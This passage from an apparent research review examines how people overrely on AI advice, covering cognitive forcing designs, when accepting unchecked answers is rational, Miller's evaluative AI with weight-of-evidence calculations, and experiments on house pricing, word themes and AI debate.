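The researchers also compared people by need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly benefited those who enjoy it. In that group, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. In the other group it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups became significantly better at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points. When people also had to pick the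 best replacement, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly. The paper reports no direct test of whether one group gained more than the other, which makes the claim of unequal benefits less secure.

Buçinca and colleagues designed these features with dual-process theory in mind, but their success doesn't establish the theory. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making reliance on the AI take more time or effort. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves less time by not thinking. Forcing should reduce overreliance under either account.

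### Forcing with language models

Tests with language models have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from law-school admission tests and estimated quantities from images. They answered first, then saw a language model's advice with one of three changes: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain parts, or an answer left implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not help people rely on the advice only when they should. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

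*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging experiment, in which 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

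Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort, but people thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Doing both exercises was no better than identifying assumptions alone. This is hard to explain if forcing works only by adding effort, since two exercises take more effort than one. The result suggests that what people think about also matters, although reviewing a plan is a different task from judging a factual answer.

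*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes two less favourable results. In one study, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. In another, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less likely still when they saw the whole solution. Leaving out steps for people to fill in may make them think, but it can also remove the step that would have exposed the mistake.

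*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the broader objection that forcing designs still explain only the answer the system recommends. A person who stops to think about the recommended answer, "Jones", may still have no information about the alternative, Miyazaki.

### When accepting without checking makes sense

Accepting an answer unchecked is not always a failure of reasoning. Checking takes effort, and it can also lead someone to abandon a right answer. We can write a simple version of the calculation as follows. Checking is worthwhile if

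*V* × [(1 − *r*) × *d* − *r* × *f*] > *C*

Here *r* is how often the system is right, *d* is the chance that checking replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and *f* is the chance that checking makes the person give up a right answer. *V* is the value of having a right answer instead of a wrong one, and *C* is the time and effort checking takes.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A person who checks its answers corrects half of the wrong ones but replaces 5% of the right ones with wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, checking fixes 50 mistakes and creates 45. Few people would think a net gain of five right answers worth the trouble of 1,000 checks.

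Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had no expertise in the topics they were asked about. When participants rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose another, they were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of the same questions, so they would have done better to accept its answers.

Steyvers and colleagues also looked at cases where an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that it included "I am not sure" when the model was likely to be wrong. People were then better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked the answer up or asked someone else.

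Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is usually right may be the best policy. Their own figures give this some support. People with access to the chatbot averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

This policy depends on knowing how reliable the system is for the kind of question being asked. A system that answers well about famous films may answer poorly about obscure ones. The policy also doesn't explain why adding an explanation makes people accept more wrong answers, since the system is no more reliable than before.

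Trusting an answer because it comes with a good explanation perhaps made more sense before language models. A person who can give detailed reasons for an answer usually knows more than one who can't, so it is reasonable to treat a good explanation as a sign of knowledge. But a language model can write detailed reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. People who seem to be processing explanations shallowly may therefore be applying a sensible rule to a source it doesn't suit.

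For a drug dose, *V* is so large that the answer may still be worth checking even if the system is right 99% of the time, provided the person can check it against something better than the system's own explanation.

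## Should a system defend one answer or lay out evidence for several?

Most question answering systems recommend one answer, and any explanation they attach supports that answer. Systems that use cognitive forcing usually do the same. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller proposed an alternative, evaluative AI, in which the person considers several candidate answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each. This is also called hypothesis-driven support because the person treats each candidate as a hypothesis to test.

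### Why Miller wants systems to stop recommending

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide and why, even when unsure. Prudence rarely offers an opinion, but asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. If you told Prudence that Jones wrote the film, Prudence might reply that Jones wrote the novel but the passage credits someone else with the film. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, because the names bias people towards Prudence and those who admire Prudence may still want Bluster when they are busy.

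The proposal draws on two accounts of how people make decisions. The philosopher Charles Peirce described abductive reasoning, in which someone notices a surprising fact, thinks of possible explanations, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on one until new evidence turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed a similar account, the Data/Frame theory, from studies of experts. Experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few "frames", then check them one by one. They use each frame to decide what data to look for, and may revise the frame based on what they find. Good decision makers look for evidence both for and against an option.

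According to Miller, a recommendation disrupts this process. A doctor trying to find the cause of a symptom must also work out why the program suggested a particular disease. People shown one option tend to fixate on it and overlook the others, which leads to overreliance. People who already favour another answer may instead ignore the system even when it is right, because the explanation gives them no way to test their own idea. Contrasting the answer with a foil doesn't solve this, because the system still gives only reasons for its own answer and against the foil.

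In a study that Miller cites, Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. A system could support that habit by recommending one answer and showing the strongest evidence against it.

The theory also fits experts better than people who ask factual questions. A doctor usually has some diagnoses in mind, but someone who asks who wrote a film may have no candidates. Miller allows the system to draw up a shortlist. His mock-up of a tool for skin lesions lists seven diagnoses and highlights three likely ones. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against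 it. A question answering system could similarly list its highest-scoring candidates, but the right answer might not be among them.

### Weighing the evidence for Miyazaki and Jones

To build such a system, developers need a way to measure how strongly a fact supports an answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence, which builds on work by the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*:

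weight of evidence = log [P(*e* | *h*) ÷ P(*e* | not *h*)]

P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(*e* | not *h*) is the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the amount by which the evidence should change a person's belief:

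log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Suppose either Miyazaki or Jones wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and a reader has no idea which, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The reader then learns two facts from the passage. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are base 10.

| Evidence | Probability if Miyazaki wrote the film | Probability if Jones wrote the film | Ratio | Weight for Miyazaki |
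|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones wrote the novel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | −0.5 |
| The passage credits Miyazaki with writing the film | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | +2.0 |
| Both | | | 30 | +1.5 |

The first fact favours Jones, because novelists sometimes adapt their own books. An explanation defending the answer "Jones" could mention only this fact. The second fact favours Miyazaki much more strongly. Together they give posterior odds of 1 × 1/3 × 90 = 30 to 1 for Miyazaki, or a probability of about 97%. With only two candidates, the weights for Jones are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

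Another reader might start fairly sure it was Jones, perhaps because a friend said so, and give Miyazaki prior odds of 1 to 10. The same evidence brings this reader to 3 to 1 in favor of Miyazaki, or 75%. The system can therefore report how strong the evidence is without knowing what each person believed beforehand.

People can also adjust the weights. Le and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by how important the person thinks that evidence is. For example, a clinician could assign zero importance to dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, even if the model gives it a high weight.

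Adding up the weights is only valid if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If two web pages copied the same mistake, it would be counted twice. The probabilities are also hard to find in question answering. A program can estimate them for house prices from past sales, but nobody has a table showing how often an encyclopedia credits the wrong person with a film. A language model would probably have to estimate them, and its estimates could be as wrong as its answers.

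A sum of weights also can't show that one fact undermines another. Yin, Miller and colleagues propose a network of arguments that support or attack each other in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026). For example, "the question is about the film" could attack the step from "Jones wrote the novel" to "Jones is the answer". A formula would calculate each candidate's strength and rank the candidates, and users could challenge any part of the network. This is a position paper with no experiment. A ranking also puts one answer at the top, and Miller had warned that people may fixate on the most likely option just as they fixate on a recommendation.

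### What happened when people priced houses

Le and colleagues tested the design on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 American houses had a low, medium or high price. The task differed from open question answering because participants knew the three possible answers in advance, and the evidence came from six features of the house, such as its age and location, instead of from text.

A simple statistical model predicted each house's price and calculated the weight of evidence for each feature. It was wrong about half of the houses. About 100 people saw its prediction and the evidence for and against that prediction. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

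| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.30 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The group that saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than the others and took about as long (around 18 minutes). But the improvement is small. Someone who always put 50% on their chosen answer would have scored 0.25, better than any of the three groups.

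With the evaluative design, people agreed with the model's mistakes about 21 percentage points less often than with the usual design, but they also disagreed with its correct predictions about seven points more often. The model was wrong half the time, which favored the evaluative design. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the additional rejections of right answers would outnumber the wrong answers avoided.

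Hiding the model's prediction reduced agreement with its mistakes just as much whether people saw evidence for one price or all three. Showing evidence for all three mainly stopped people from missing the model's correct predictions. The study lacked an obvious fourth group that saw a recommendation and evidence for every option.

In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those shown evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence most often on 10 of the 12 houses, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But wrong evidence could mislead them even without a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and strongly away from a high one, and everyone in that group chose medium.

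Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, later built a working version of the skin-lesion tool. They found that adding weight of evidence left the image model about as accurate as before, but they did not test whether it helped doctors.

### Does a recommendation change how much evidence people need?

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) included the combination missing from the house-price study. Benk and Miller showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI's advice, which GPT-4 had generated beforehand, was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. The others had a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or evidence to explore without a recommendation.

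Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The extra time was much greater than in the house-price study.

Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they reported a theme:

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes that a person spots, *F* is the share of absent themes that the person wrongly reports, and *Z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A higher *c* means the person demands more evidence. All three designs with a recommendation lowered *c*, by 0.19 to 0.34, and tools for exploring alternatives did not remove the effect. Evidence without a recommendation lowered *c* by only 0.09, which could be chance. People with more knowledge of the task told real themes from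 false ones better, but their *c* was no different.

Benk and Miller call the change a "hidden bias". It could matter a great deal in a criminal investigation, where a lower threshold means more false accusations. But people without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, well above the neutral value of zero, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which kind of mistake is worse.

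### Two-sided arguments about factual claims

The closest tests to Miller's design that use written arguments about factual claims come from research on debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Debate differs from Miller's design because each AI tries to win, and the person doesn't choose which hypotheses to explore. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, and that answer is right about half the time.

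Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played every adviser and debater, and participants could question it over three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser.

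Whether showing people both sides works better than giving them a single adviser depends on how often that adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues' figures, combined across cases, show that people were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and about 37% after hearing an incorrect one. With debate, their accuracy was about 14 points lower than with a correct adviser and about 33 points higher than with an incorrect one. If people responded in the same way whatever the adviser's accuracy, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would do better than debate.

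In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate group had started below chance, so part of its gain may be a return towards the average. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and the final difference of nine points could easily be chance with groups that small.

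Of the people who read a debate and then judged alone or joined a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. So a debate may help people recognise when they still don't know.

Other displays put both sides into one explanation. Si and colleagues had a language model explain why a claim might be true and why it might be false. The two-sided explanations reduced overreliance compared with one-sided ones, but did not help people significantly more than search results did. Palod and colleagues tested arguments for and against a single answer, with no alternatives, and got encouraging but statistically weak results.

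A system can also show several answers without arguing for any of them. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people saw ten responses from a language model to the same factual question. Some took agreement between the responses as a sign that the answer was right. That can help when a model is guessing, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it ten times. A bare list also leaves the reader to choose without showing which answer is more credible. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes this point about prediction sets, which are lists of candidates built to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

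### The case for recommending one answer

Recommending an answer is usually faster, and most people who ask who wrote a film don't want to investigate. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when decisions are made at scale, stakes are low or time is short. He intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. He also concedes that evaluative AI takes more effort to use and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

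Many questions also have one answer that the reader can check immediately. If the system answers "Miyazaki" and shows the sentence that credits him with writing the film, evidence for Jones adds little unless the system may have chosen the wrong work.

The most serious objection is that a balanced display can make a false answer look credible. Someone who reads one paragraph for Miyazaki and another for Jones may conclude that the matter is open. This seems to happen in practice, since people lost 14 points when a debate replaced a correct adviser. Showing the weight of evidence should reduce the danger, because the reader can see that one fact is far stronger than the other. But a language model asked to argue for both answers may write two equally persuasive paragraphs, so Miller's design can meet the objection only if the weights are accurate.

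### What would decide the matter

Neither approach has enough evidence to support it. Yin and colleagues say the practical development of evaluative AI is still in its early stages, and the experiments so far have used closed sets of options or assigned advocates.

A better test would use open questions and mistakes that a current system actually makes. One group would see the recommended answer with its explanation, another would see evidence for and against the leading candidates, and a third would see both. A fourth should get only the source passages, since Si and colleagues found search results hard to improve on. The first three groups would need access to the same facts, or a difference between them might only show that one had more information.

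The researchers should also vary the system's accuracy, because the estimates above suggest that the better design changes when accuracy is around 70% to 76%. They should leave the right answer out of some shortlists to see whether people notice. The judges would have to be people, because most of the language models that Carro and colleagues tested did not reliably benefit from debate.

Miller's design of laying out several answers would deserve wide use if it still helped when the system was right 95% of the time and the benefit justified the extra minutes. If it helped only when the system was often wrong, designers could keep it for questions on which the system is unsure. They would need calibrated confidence to identify those questions.
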